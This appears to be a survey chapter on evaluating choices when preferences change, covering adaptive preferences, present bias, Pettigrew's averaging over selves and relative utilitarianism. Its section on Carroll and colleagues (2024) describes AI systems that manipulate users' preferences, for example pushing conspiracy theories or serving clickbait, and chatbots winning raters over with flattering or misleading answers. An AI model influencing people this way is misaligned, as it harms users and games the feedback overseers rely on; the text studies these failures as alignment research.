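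Even strong evidence about consumers would not settle the question for policies, because people set a policy's objective and can set it in other ways. Suppose the company responds to complaints by giving each new version a weight of 0.8 on whichever score its predecessor did worst on. After delivering (9,3), the company values (3,9) at 7.8 and the current practice at 4.2, so it switches. After delivering (3,9), it has the opposite weights and switches back. These preferences are anti-adaptive, and asking for approval again after the change would expose the problem at the first step, which it does not do in the three-practice cycle.

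### Whether approval is a sign of improvement

A series of changes that never returns to its start can still end badly. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" before von Weizsäcker did, to describe people who come to disdain what they cannot have, like the fox with the sour grapes. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that the two ideas are closely related. Vanberg raises the objection using alcohol and tobacco, where preferences clearly adapt but few people would choose the whole path in advance. He thinks the improvement axiom is plausible for learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for acquiring a taste for cigarettes.

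In the two-good example, the consumer would accept (30,1.4) after (15,2), and then (64,1). By the tastes he had at the start, (64,1) is worth 1.97, against 4.00 for the basket he gave up. Further steps could bring that value arbitrarily close to zero if the amount of good 1 grows fast enough. V rises throughout, and no step takes the consumer back to an earlier basket. The theorem therefore does not limit how much he can lose by his original standard.

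Von Weizsäcker would ask why the original standard should have that authority. Economists used to condemn persuasive advertising for distorting people's true preferences, meaning the ones people had before they saw the advertisement. He sees no reason to treat those preferences as the true ones if preferences change with experience anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the first standard is right, but it doesn't show that the last one is better.

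His answer for addiction is different and depends on dropping the assumption that long-run habits are the same whatever the starting point. With two goods, he says, V still exists without that assumption, but a consumer with a fixed budget may settle at either of two baskets, depending on which side of a watershed between them the consumer's initial tastes fall. A smoker may be stuck at the worse basket. An improvement sequence to the better one exists, but its early steps cost more than the budget allows, and small experiments within the budget only make the smoker worse off by present tastes. The smoker may therefore need outside help to reach the better basket. Advertising that pushes people across the watershed towards the worse basket may, in his view, justify government intervention.

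The same applies to institutions. Britain, Germany and Switzerland finance health care differently, and he believes that people in each country strongly prefer their own system. He suspects that the three systems differ in V, so two of the countries could improve. But nobody in those countries has observed V, and people's stated preferences favour keeping the current system. An evaluator who knows only that each change was approved cannot tell a better stopping point from a worse one.

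### Ranking positions for people who disagree

Vanberg also considers a case where V ranks z above x but a person at x prefers x. If V shows what is truly better for him, someone could use it to justify forcing him to z, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. The improvement axiom would not support this, because it says that a person would choose a sequence of steps, whereas V ranks single positions. Agreeing to every step of a route is different from agreeing to be moved straight to its end. Someone who thinks that people should choose for themselves can hold that view without a single correct ranking, whether or not preferences are adaptive.

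Von Weizsäcker does not propose such coercion; he favours gradual reform and gives up the search for a global optimum. But he also praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against beforehand and come to like once they are on the market. In the assistant example, both (9,3) and (3,9) get this kind of approval after the change, because each is best by the weights it induces. Such approval therefore cannot show that either is an improvement on the other.

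How people came to approve also matters. Elsewhere von Weizsäcker accepts preferences as a measure of welfare only if several influences compete to shape them. But competition does not ensure that people examine what they have come to want. Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked terminally ill patients to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend life, on forms that had one option or neither already ticked. Of the patients whose form had comfort care ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 66 per cent when neither option was ticked and 43 per cent when life extension was. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and offered everyone the chance to change their choice, but only 2 of 132 patients did. A patient's later approval of an option was therefore weak evidence that it suited them better than the alternative.

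### What to compare before approving a change

To detect a circle or a long drift, an evaluator has to compare each new version with all earlier ones, using the earlier objectives as well as the current one. In the three-practice cycle, each proposed practice is the best of all three by the weights then in force, so comparing it with past practices by those weights alone would not reveal the cycle. By the weights induced by practice 1, however, practice 3 is worth 3.9, less than either practice 1 or practice 2. The company can calculate this when considering the second change, one step before the circle closes. In the two-good example, the second step also fails by the original tastes, with (15,2) scoring 3.53 against 4.00.

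Such an objection does not mean that the change is wrong, since the earlier objective may have been the worse one. It does mean that the approvals so far do not add up to an improvement by every standard in the series. Requiring every step to be better by one fixed standard would rule out circles, because the value by that standard would always rise, but it would also block any later change that was not better by that standard. A less strict option is to keep a record of each version's objective along with its outputs, which the evaluator can use to judge every proposal by all the recorded objectives. People who compare successive AI releases for regressions already keep part of such a record when they rerun old tests on new models.

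## Letting one stage's preferences decide

When the recorded objectives disagree about a plan, the simplest way to get a ranking is to use only one of them. A single objective can rank every plan, but the evaluator needs a reason for choosing it. The obvious candidates are the first and last versions of the objective. A third rule uses every version, but applies each one only to its own stage.

For the assistant under external drift, the three rules give these totals over the whole run:

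| Rule | Keep | Compromise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 values every outcome | 23.4 | 22.8 | 18 |
| Version 2 values every outcome | 12.6 | 19.2 | 18 |
| Each version values its own stage | 18 | 23.7 | 21.6 |

Keep ranks first under version 0's weights and last under the other two rules. Compromise ranks above Shift under all three, because at every stage each version values Compromise's outcome at least as highly as Shift's.

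### The first stage

Economists who study present bias often use the first stage's preferences. The rationale, as Caliendo and Findley explain it, is that people set themselves goals and then fail to meet them through poor self-control, so a policymaker who holds them to those goals is serving their own aims. In Caliendo and Findley's models, the person also consumes nothing at stage 0 and only forms a view about the later stages, so the preferences at stage 0 cannot favour that stage's own consumption.

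Caliendo and Findley's result that commitment can benefit every stage is the best support for this rule. They add that the rule is therefore less paternalistic than it looks. If all the stages could step outside time and choose between committing to the first stage's plan and not committing, they would all choose to commit. Each later stage would still prefer a different plan to the first stage's.

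Critics question why the first self's preferences should decide. Caliendo and Findley quote Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote in 2004 that this approach has the planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". The first self no longer exists by the time the plan restrains anyone. Ariel Rubinstein asked in 2006 why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare, and reported the complaint that the criterion is arbitrary. Asheim likewise finds it hard to justify treating the first self as a dictator, even if that self has no decision to make.

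The commitment result does not fully answer these critics. It shows that the first stage's plan can be good for everyone, but this depends on counting the later stages' gains, so it is no reason to give the first stage special authority. Rasmusen's case for combining a ban with a payment between selves does not require the first self to be the judge either.

In the assistant example, the rule brings no such gains. All three plans deliver (9,3) at stage 0, so version 0 has no stake of its own in the choice. It is as disinterested as Caliendo and Findley's first stage, but it still gives accuracy a weight of 0.8, while version 2 gives it 0.2. Holding the company to Keep would give version 2 half of what it gets from Compromise.

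Which version counts as first also depends on where the record begins. If the company found that it had run an earlier version with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, that version's weights would decide the ranking, and Compromise would move above Keep even though the outcomes being compared had not changed.

### Preferences without present bias

If the stages differ only because of present bias, an evaluator can remove the bias by setting β to 1. This gives long-run utility, which discounts each later period by δ alone and is the most common welfare criterion in work on present bias.

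Asheim describes two ways to justify it. One treats a β below 1 as a defect in the person's decision making, which the evaluator corrects. The other assumes that the person has nothing to decide at stage 0 and that only their preferences at that stage count. Every outcome being ranked then lies in the future, so β reduces the value of each by the same proportion and does not affect the ranking. This second justification is the first-stage rule, so the same objections apply.

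The first justification needs an argument that the bias is a mistake. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, warns against assuming that people have "true preferences" for an economist to recover. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into one judgement only when they have to, for example to make a choice or answer a question about their well-being. If he is right, there may be no unbiased preference underneath the biased one.

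Asheim's own objection concerns the chore. Suppose again that the person does it with the same probability q at every stage where it is still undone. The table compares the value of this plan to a stage that faces the chore with its long-run utility, 15q/(1 + 4q):

| q | Value to a stage facing the chore | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.72 | 1.03 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Long-run utility rises until q = 1, so maximizing it means doing the chore at once, even though every stage that faces the chore prefers any q between 1/2 and 1 to q = 1. These stages most prefer a q of about 0.72.

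The loss is only 0.03, and a stage before the chore could be done would agree with long-run utility. It would value the plan at 6q/(1 + 4q), which is highest at q = 1. The objection is therefore mainly to the claim that long-run utility reflects the person's own preferences, since the preferences it reflects are those of someone who doesn't yet have to do the work.

The assistant's versions have no present bias, so the long-run utility rule has nothing to correct. That rule can settle a conflict between stages only if they would agree without present bias.

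### The last stage

The best case for letting the last stage decide is that people often refine what they want as they gain experience, and someone looking back knows how things turned out. Version 2 could judge from a record of all three stages, while version 0 had to rely on forecasts.

However, this argument supports using the last version's information more than it supports adopting its objective. Justifying version 2's weights would require showing that they came from learning something about what makes an answer good, but in the example they change on a schedule.

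The last stage is also only the last so far. If a version 3 brought back weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Keep would rank first over the same three stages. If a company expects to continue replacing its policy, no stage is final, and each replacement could reverse the ranking of everything before it.

### Each stage valuing its own outcome

The third rule treats the stages alike and uses each stage's preferences to judge the outcome at that stage. This seems reasonable because the outcome matters most directly to whoever lives through it. In the assistant example, the rule favours Compromise however the versions' scales compare, because each version rates Compromise's outcome at its own stage at least as highly as any other plan's.

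The rule reaches this result by excluding what a version wants for any stage but its own. Version 0 prefers (9,3) to (6,9) at stage 2, but only version 2's preference counts there. The rule therefore leaves out most of what someone wants if she wants to finish a long project or to be honest for the rest of her life, though it leaves out nothing for someone who wants only to be comfortable in the present.

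The rule has a more serious problem when the drift is induced, and the path-wise test shares it. With external drift, the rule ranks Shift above Keep, by 21.6 to 18. If Keep instead preserves version 0's weights to the end, it scores 7.8 at every stage and wins by 23.4 to 21.6. Users get the same answers in both cases. Keep gains 5.4 points only because the rule now scores its answers at stages 1 and 2 by version 0's weights.

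### When a choice can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems whose users' preferences change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Normally one fixed function R gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. The transition rule becomes

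T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change the person as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

In this model, a policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all the steps, including steps when a different θ is in force. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that could arise. The assistant's problem is normatively ambiguous even under external drift, because Keep is the best of the three plans for version 0 and Compromise is the best for version 2.

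Treating θ as part of the state and writing down a single reward function doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone must still decide which θ should evaluate each step. Using whichever θ is in force amounts to the rule that each stage values its own outcome. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once an evaluator has decided how to value whole histories, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, with the past recorded in the state and the whole reward given at the end. The only choice the model leaves open is therefore who the evaluator should be.

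Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives −100 to seeing them and 10 to being left alone. Once they have influenced him, he gives 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural state. Over three steps, starting from the natural state, the totals are:

| Who evaluates | System does nothing | System always influences |
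|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, for all steps | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob, for all steps | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories even for times when he would enjoy them, and influenced Bob wants them even for times when he would not enjoy them. Influence ranks higher in the last two rows because it changes who evaluates.

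When Bob values each step as it happens, H steps of influence are worth −100 + 100(H − 1), against 10H for doing nothing, so influence is better only from three steps on. The loss from changing Bob occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, this rule favors the change over any long enough period, however large the initial loss. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues has the same flaw.

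Using Bob's final preferences is worse, because the system then needs only one step. It shows him one conspiracy theory, which changes his preferences so that he gives that step a score of 100.

The first-stage rule protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he later stops being one by chance and asks the system to stop influencing him, it will influence him back, because it still evaluates outcomes with his original reward function. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob about his preferences again may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

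It can even push a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant could give him the motivation he lacks. But once he is a poet, he will dislike that life and value each step of it at −10. A system that follows his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely, even though he no longer has that ambition.

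A defender of letting each stage value its own outcome could say that the conspiracy example proves nothing, because influenced Bob may be better off if he really gains 100 at each step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes evaluations made in different states share a scale and can meaningfully be added. If natural Bob could restate his −100 so that it outweighed all the later gains, influenced Bob could raise his own figures in response, and the exchange could continue indefinitely.

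They also point out that this rule can reject a policy that every reward function ranks first. In a variant of the assistant example, version 0 stays in force unless the company delivers (6,6) at stage 1, which brings in a version with weights of 1.6 and 0.4 at stage 2. The new version ranks everything as version 0 does but gives twice the points. Delivering (9,3) throughout scores 23.4. Delivering (9,3), (6,6) and (6,6) scores 7.8 + 6 + 12 = 25.8, although both versions prefer the first plan.

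### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a failure for each:

| Objective | What it uses to evaluate a policy | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the preferences then in force | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The preferences in force at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
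| Initial reward | The preferences in force at the start | Locks them in, or satisfies them at the later self's expense |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Cannot credit improvements beyond those, and still turns Derek into a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
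| Myopic reward | The present step alone | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone must justify the pick, and the policy may lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences that could arise, compared with inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

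They relate the first three to existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the first, since users click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second, because a flattering or misleading answer can win over the rater. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on them over long conversations comes close to the third.

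Shortening a system's planning horizon removes only some kinds of influence. A system that plans only one step ahead cannot carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it will serve clickbait, because its planning includes the immediate reward and not the later loss of the user's trust. A system with a longer horizon would avoid the clickbait but might carry out the slow campaign.

Some philosophers have proposed judging by what a person would want if she were fully informed, impartial and calm, rather than by what she wants at any actual stage. This avoids favouring a stage merely because it comes early or late. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever be in that ideal state, so evaluators would have to guess what she would want, and their guesses could differ.

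### Influence that nobody would object to

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, returns to unanimity. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ that could arise,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total of R_θ under policy π. ParetoUD picks a policy that meets this condition and that no other such policy dominates. It permits influence, but only if no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Tutoring and therapy might qualify, since changing people is much of their purpose.

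The guarantee is stronger than that of any other objective in the table, but it has serious drawbacks. In the conspiracy example, only inaction qualifies, because natural Bob loses from any influence. A policy can also be ruled out because of preferences the person might never have. For example, influenced Bob's preferences could rule out a warning about conspiracy theories, even though the warning was meant to keep Bob from developing those preferences.

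The test's result also depends on the baseline, even when the outcomes stay the same. If the company treats Keep as inaction, Compromise fails because version 0 loses 0.6 over the whole run, even though versions 1 and 2 gain 3 and 6.6. If it treats Shift as inaction, Compromise passes, with gains of 4.8, 3 and 1.2 for the three versions, while Keep fails because version 2 loses 5.4. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what inaction means for a real system.

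Influence that passes the test may still look doubtful. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy. Charlie ends up drinking the amount he originally wanted, but he worries that it is not enough and now values his position at −5. They mark the result as hard to assess.

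### The same numbers with a different story

An evaluator can't determine from the numbers alone which stage's preferences to trust. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, whose case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10, but when energised she rates them 100 and −100.

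Many people would trust natural Bob over influenced Bob, but energised Diana over tired Diana. If they are right about both, no rule that uses only the numbers and the transitions can give the right answer in both cases. Treating the two cases differently requires looking at how the change came about and whether it was the sort of influence a person could accept. Some would say instead that the trainer should leave Diana alone, a view Carroll and colleagues take seriously.

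*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up this point using the same model, and starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It agrees that the right behaviour for an AI system can't be determined until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences count, and argues that robustness to such changes is not enough by itself. It proposes that designers make how people's evaluations develop over a long interaction part of the objective. That seems a better target than people's evaluations at any one moment, but it requires a standard of good development, which will be as open to dispute as the choice of which preferences count.

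*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports an empirical study of people's moral preferences over time and asks whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference or the later one. It finds that methods which learn from choices alone are poor at revealing how and why people changed. This is a practical obstacle for every rule in this section, because the same two recorded choices could result from inattention or from reflection. Someone who answers differently the second time because she wasn't paying attention has no new objective, so there is no conflict to resolve. If she has thought the matter over, her later answer deserves more weight.

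### Earlier and later selves in philosophy

Philosophers have asked what could give one self authority over another. Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a man most wanted to be a poet when he was young but no longer wants it, and Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who looks forward to a swim tomorrow usually wants it only if she will still feel like swimming, so she wouldn't object to staying at home if she lost the desire. The young man wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy theories is also unconditional, since it covers times when he would enjoy them.

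This explains why some changes of preference create no conflict, and it gives an evaluator a definite question to ask about an early objective. It does not show that an unconditional desire should prevail, since influenced Bob's desire to see conspiracy theories is also unconditional.

In another of Parfit's cases, a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for release as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks that she could reasonably believe herself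 still bound to the young man, and that his older self cannot release her.

The earlier self in this case has more in his favor than coming first. He foresaw the change, judged it in advance to be a corruption, and got his wife to make a promise. Nothing similar supports the preferences of version 0 of the assistant. But the older man could describe the same change as growing up. The promise may bind his wife, but it doesn't show whether the younger or the older man is right about the land.

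Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) deals with choices that shape the preferences by which a person will judge them. Someone may know that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Bykvist argues that what it is prudent for her to do depends on her attitude to a life while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

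This removes the objections of selves who never exist, such as the influenced Bob who could veto a warning. It also brings back the problem of scale, because the evaluator has to compare how strongly she would favour each life while living it. Unless the principle limits how her attitudes may form, it would also count in favour of turning Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just that way, and was happy, though his earlier self would have been dismayed. Ullmann-Margalit calls such a choice "opting" when a person makes it knowingly, cannot undo it, and will have different beliefs and desires because of it. She argues that the usual account of rational choice does not cover these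 cases, because it relies on one set of preferences and the person's standards differ before and after the choice. People can also avoid opting by "drifting", taking small steps without ever facing the large choice as a whole, much like a company that approves one version at a time.

L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the earlier self may not understand what she is choosing. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and these experiences also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Someone who has not become a vampire cannot know what it would be like, and the vampires who assure her that it is wonderful are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

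In the assistant example, the company can separate better information from changed weights by applying the old objective to the new data. Paul's cases don't allow this, because the person can get the information only by going through the change. The earlier self doesn't yet have the new preferences but doesn't know what the experience is like, while the later self knows but may approve of the change because of how it was changed.

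## Combining the preferences of several stages

An evaluator who has no good reason to rely on a single stage can give every stage some weight. This produces a full ranking, which Pareto dominance often doesn't produce. Unlike Pareto dominance, it requires the evaluator to judge how much each stage counts and how a point of value on one stage's scale compares with a point on another's.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

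In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that must decide together. In one of his cases, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Given her present values, conservation work would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

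Pettigrew keeps the usual rule of maximising expected utility and changes only the utility function. Let P(s) be the probability that the person now gives to state s if she takes option a. A state specifies what happens and also which utility function she has at each time. If u_{s,i} is her utility function at time i and α_{s,i} is the weight of that self, the option is worth

V(a) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_i α_{s,i} u_{s,i}(a),

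where the weights in each state sum to 1 and u_{s,i}(a) is the value, to the self at time i, of what a leads to in s. The beliefs are those of the present self alone. Each self values the whole outcome, including the parts that other selves will live through.

Suppose Aneri now values conservation at 7 and police work at 3, and that after police training she would value police work at 7.2. If we leave out her past selves and weight her present and future selves equally, police work is worth 5.1 and conservation 7. Police work wins only if her future self gets more than 95 per cent of the weight. A change of values can therefore raise an option's overall value, but her present self's lower valuation still reduces it. Pettigrew later used this account to assess nudges, which steer people's choices and can change the values by which people later approve of them.

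For the assistant under external drift, averaging the versions' values gives a single weight on accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.8. If the versions count equally, that weight is 0.5, and over the whole run Compromise scores 21 while Keep and Shift score 18 each. Keep overtakes Compromise only when the weight on accuracy exceeds 0.75. For that to happen when versions 1 and 2 count equally, version 0 would need about 89 per cent of the total weight across versions. The company can therefore choose Compromise without settling exactly how much each version counts.

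In closer cases, the weights need a defence, and Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on them. Future selves have a claim to some weight because they will live with the decision, and past selves may have one because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. He also considers Parfit's view that a person may give less weight to future selves who are less closely connected to her.

Weights that depend on closeness change as the person moves through time, and this can bring back the conflict that averaging was meant to resolve. Suppose the version in force gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. The averaged accuracy weight is then 0.575 when version 0 is in force and 0.425 when version 2 is. If the choice for stage 2 is between (9,3) and (3,9), the options score 6.45 and 5.55 under version 0, and the scores are reversed under version 2. The philosopher Arif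 Ahmed objected to Parfit that people who weight their selves in this way are exploitable, since someone could get them to pay for a plan and later pay again to undo it. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational. Even so, a company that wants its ranking to last would have to fix the weights in advance.

### Putting the selves on one scale

Averaging brings back the problem that an objective doesn't fix the zero or the unit of its scale. Pettigrew compares averaging unadjusted utilities to averaging Celsius readings from the northern hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the southern. Under external drift, only the units matter, because adding a constant to version 2's values raises every plan's average by the same amount. If the choice determines which self will exist, the zeros matter too. Adding 10 to every value that Aneri's police self assigns would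 leave that self's ranking unchanged, but it would raise the average for police work from 5.1 to 10.1, well above the average for conservation.

Pettigrew examines several ways to put different selves' values on a common scale. The zero-one rule gives every self's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. Other rules assume that particular outcomes have the same value for every self, or that the difference in value between two particular outcomes is the same for every self. Another kind of rule assumes that the difference between two outcomes for one self equals the difference between a different pair of outcomes for another self.

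Paul's transformative experiences also make averaging difficult, because a person facing one cannot know what her later self's utilities would be. One can still apply the formula by treating each utility function she might acquire as a separate state with its own probability, perhaps estimated from what happened to other people. Paul answers that a decision based on such statistics would no longer be authentically the person's own. This objection is serious for someone deciding whether to become a parent, but much less so for a company choosing a software policy.

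The result can also depend on how finely the evaluator describes the outcomes. Pettigrew's example is a decision about adopting a child called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting is always worth 1. Adopting is always worth 2 if the description omits Sophie's temperament. But as evidence comes in, the parent's values for the two temperaments change. When he thinks one temperament is three times as likely as the other, he values the likelier one at 6 and the other at −10. Pettigrew averages over three dates and calculates that adopting is worth 2 if the description omits temperament and 0 if it includes it, so adopting ranks above not adopting in the first case and below it in the second.

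The figure of 0 comes from probabilities that make Sophie's temperament independent of the evidence about it. They leave some chance that she is an introvert even when the parent has become certain that she is an extrovert. If the probabilities reflect the evidence, the detailed calculation also gives 2. The problem can still arise when values change for reasons unconnected with evidence. Suppose the parent comes to want whichever temperament the child lacks, without learning which that is, and values the actual temperament at −10 and the other at 14. He thinks the two temperaments equally likely, so he values adoption in general at 2, but he values what has happened at −10.

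Pettigrew answers by describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, so that more detail would change nothing. For the assistant, the company would have to record speed now if a later version's objective might include it.

### Best option 1, worst option 0

The zero-one rule looks like a convenient convention, but Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive it from axioms. Adding up utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. They begin from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual preferences can meet all of the following conditions:

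- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It does not make one individual a dictator.
- It ignores preferences over options that are not available (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumes menu independence, which means that removing an option never changes the ranking of the others.

They strengthen the first three conditions. The combined preference must satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, favour any option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and not depend on who holds which preferences. They then weaken one of the other two, the menu condition, so that it requires only that the ranking stay the same when comparable options are removed. An option is comparable if each individual is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options,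 which may differ between individuals.

With this change, exactly one rule satisfies the axioms. It scales each individual's scores so that the best available option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds the scores across individuals. Someone who is indifferent among all the options contributes 0 to each. Weakening the independence condition instead gives the same rule, except that "best" and "worst" refer to all possible options, available or not. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n individuals, or ten for three stages.

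The proof starts with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the individuals and the group all satisfy the axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. To find the weights, we can consider, for each individual, an option that is best for them and worst for everyone else. These options differ only in whom they favour, so an impartial group must be indifferent among them, which makes the weights on the 0-to-1 scales equal.

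Applied to the assistant's forward-looking payoffs under external drift, the rule gives:

| Plan | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Compromise | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 2.89 |

Compromise wins easily, and Keep beats Shift. If the company finds it can't deliver Compromise, the scales change. Shift becomes the best remaining option at stage 2 and rises to 1, stage 1 is indifferent, and Keep and Shift tie at 1 each. The axioms allow this because Compromise is not comparable, in that versions 1 and 2 both prefer it to any lottery between the other two.

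Using all possible options instead of the available ones would keep the ranking of Keep and Shift stable when Compromise drops out, but someone would have to decide which options are possible. Suppose the list also includes a failure in which the assistant scores (0,0) at stages 1 and 2. Keep then totals 2.30 and Shift 2.38, so their order reverses even though nobody would choose the failure.

Peitler and Schlag defend the use of such context with an example from David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x would give them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. Someone who knew only these preferences might side with the four. If we also know how each child ranks an outcome in which that child dies, we can see how little the extra toy matters. Context helps here, but the rule still treats the gap between worst and best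 outcomes as equally important for every party, so a stage that could gain or lose very little would count as much as one with a great deal at stake.

Like any rule that adds up stages, this one depends on how the evaluator divides time. If Keep and Shift were the only options, splitting stage 0 into two stages with the same objective would break the tie, giving Keep 2 points and Shift 1.

Peitler and Schlag apply the rule to a present-biased person who divides a fixed amount of consumption over several periods. They assume that each stage ignores consumption before its own date. Take three stages, with β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5, and let consuming an amount c be worth √c. The shares that different rules recommend are:

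| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage's preferences | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Long-run utility | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Relative utilitarianism | 15% | 32% | 53% |

Relative utilitarianism favours late consumption because people value what happens at stage 3 during all three stages, but value what happens at stage 1 only during stage 1. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that this result comes from their assumption that people don't value past consumption, and they leave open whether that assumption is plausible. If people continued to value what they had already enjoyed, relative utilitarianism would favour late consumption less.

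Peitler and Schlag also use the assumption to criticise long-run utility. Suppose someone without present bias gives up 1 unit of utility at stage 1 for 1.25 at stage 2. With δ = 4/5, stage 1 is indifferent and stage 2 gains, so strong Pareto requires the change, but the two streams have equal long-run utility. Economists usually see no conflict here, because the person never wants to revise a plan. Peitler and Schlag see one because stage 2 would have liked stage 1 to save more.

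### Two evaluators with different discount rates

A different problem arises when the parties discount the future at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple who share all their consumption and add up their utilities. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility on one day or 15 on the next:

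| When they could have the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

Today they would take 10 now, but if the choice is for tomorrow they plan to wait for the 15. When tomorrow comes, the same sum is 20 for the 10 and 19.5 for the 15, so they abandon the plan. Neither has changed their mind, since Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. Their joint preference has a present bias because Constantine discounts later payoffs more heavily than Patience does, which gives her more influence over distant choices than over near ones.

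Jackson and Yariv prove that every other way of combining the two preferences also has this problem, unless it ignores one of them. Suppose that a joint utility function respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent in their sense. A theorem of Tjalling Koopmans then implies that it discounts at a constant rate, with some joint discount factor d.

If d were higher than both individuals' factors, the joint function would sometimes accept a delay that both reject, and if it were lower than both, it would reject some delays that both accept. The interesting case is when d lies between them. Take the average, 0.65, and consider a change that adds 41 units of utility today, removes 130 tomorrow and adds 100 the day after. For someone with discount factor δ, the change is worth

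41 − 130δ + 100δ².

This is 1 for both Constantine and Patience, but −1.25 at a factor of 0.65. The joint function would therefore reject a change that they both want. The formula's graph is a parabola that dips below zero between their two factors, and a similar change exists for any d in between. So d must equal one person's factor. Jackson and Yariv then show that the joint function must also value each day's consumption as that person does, which makes that person, or the group of people who share that factor, a dictator.

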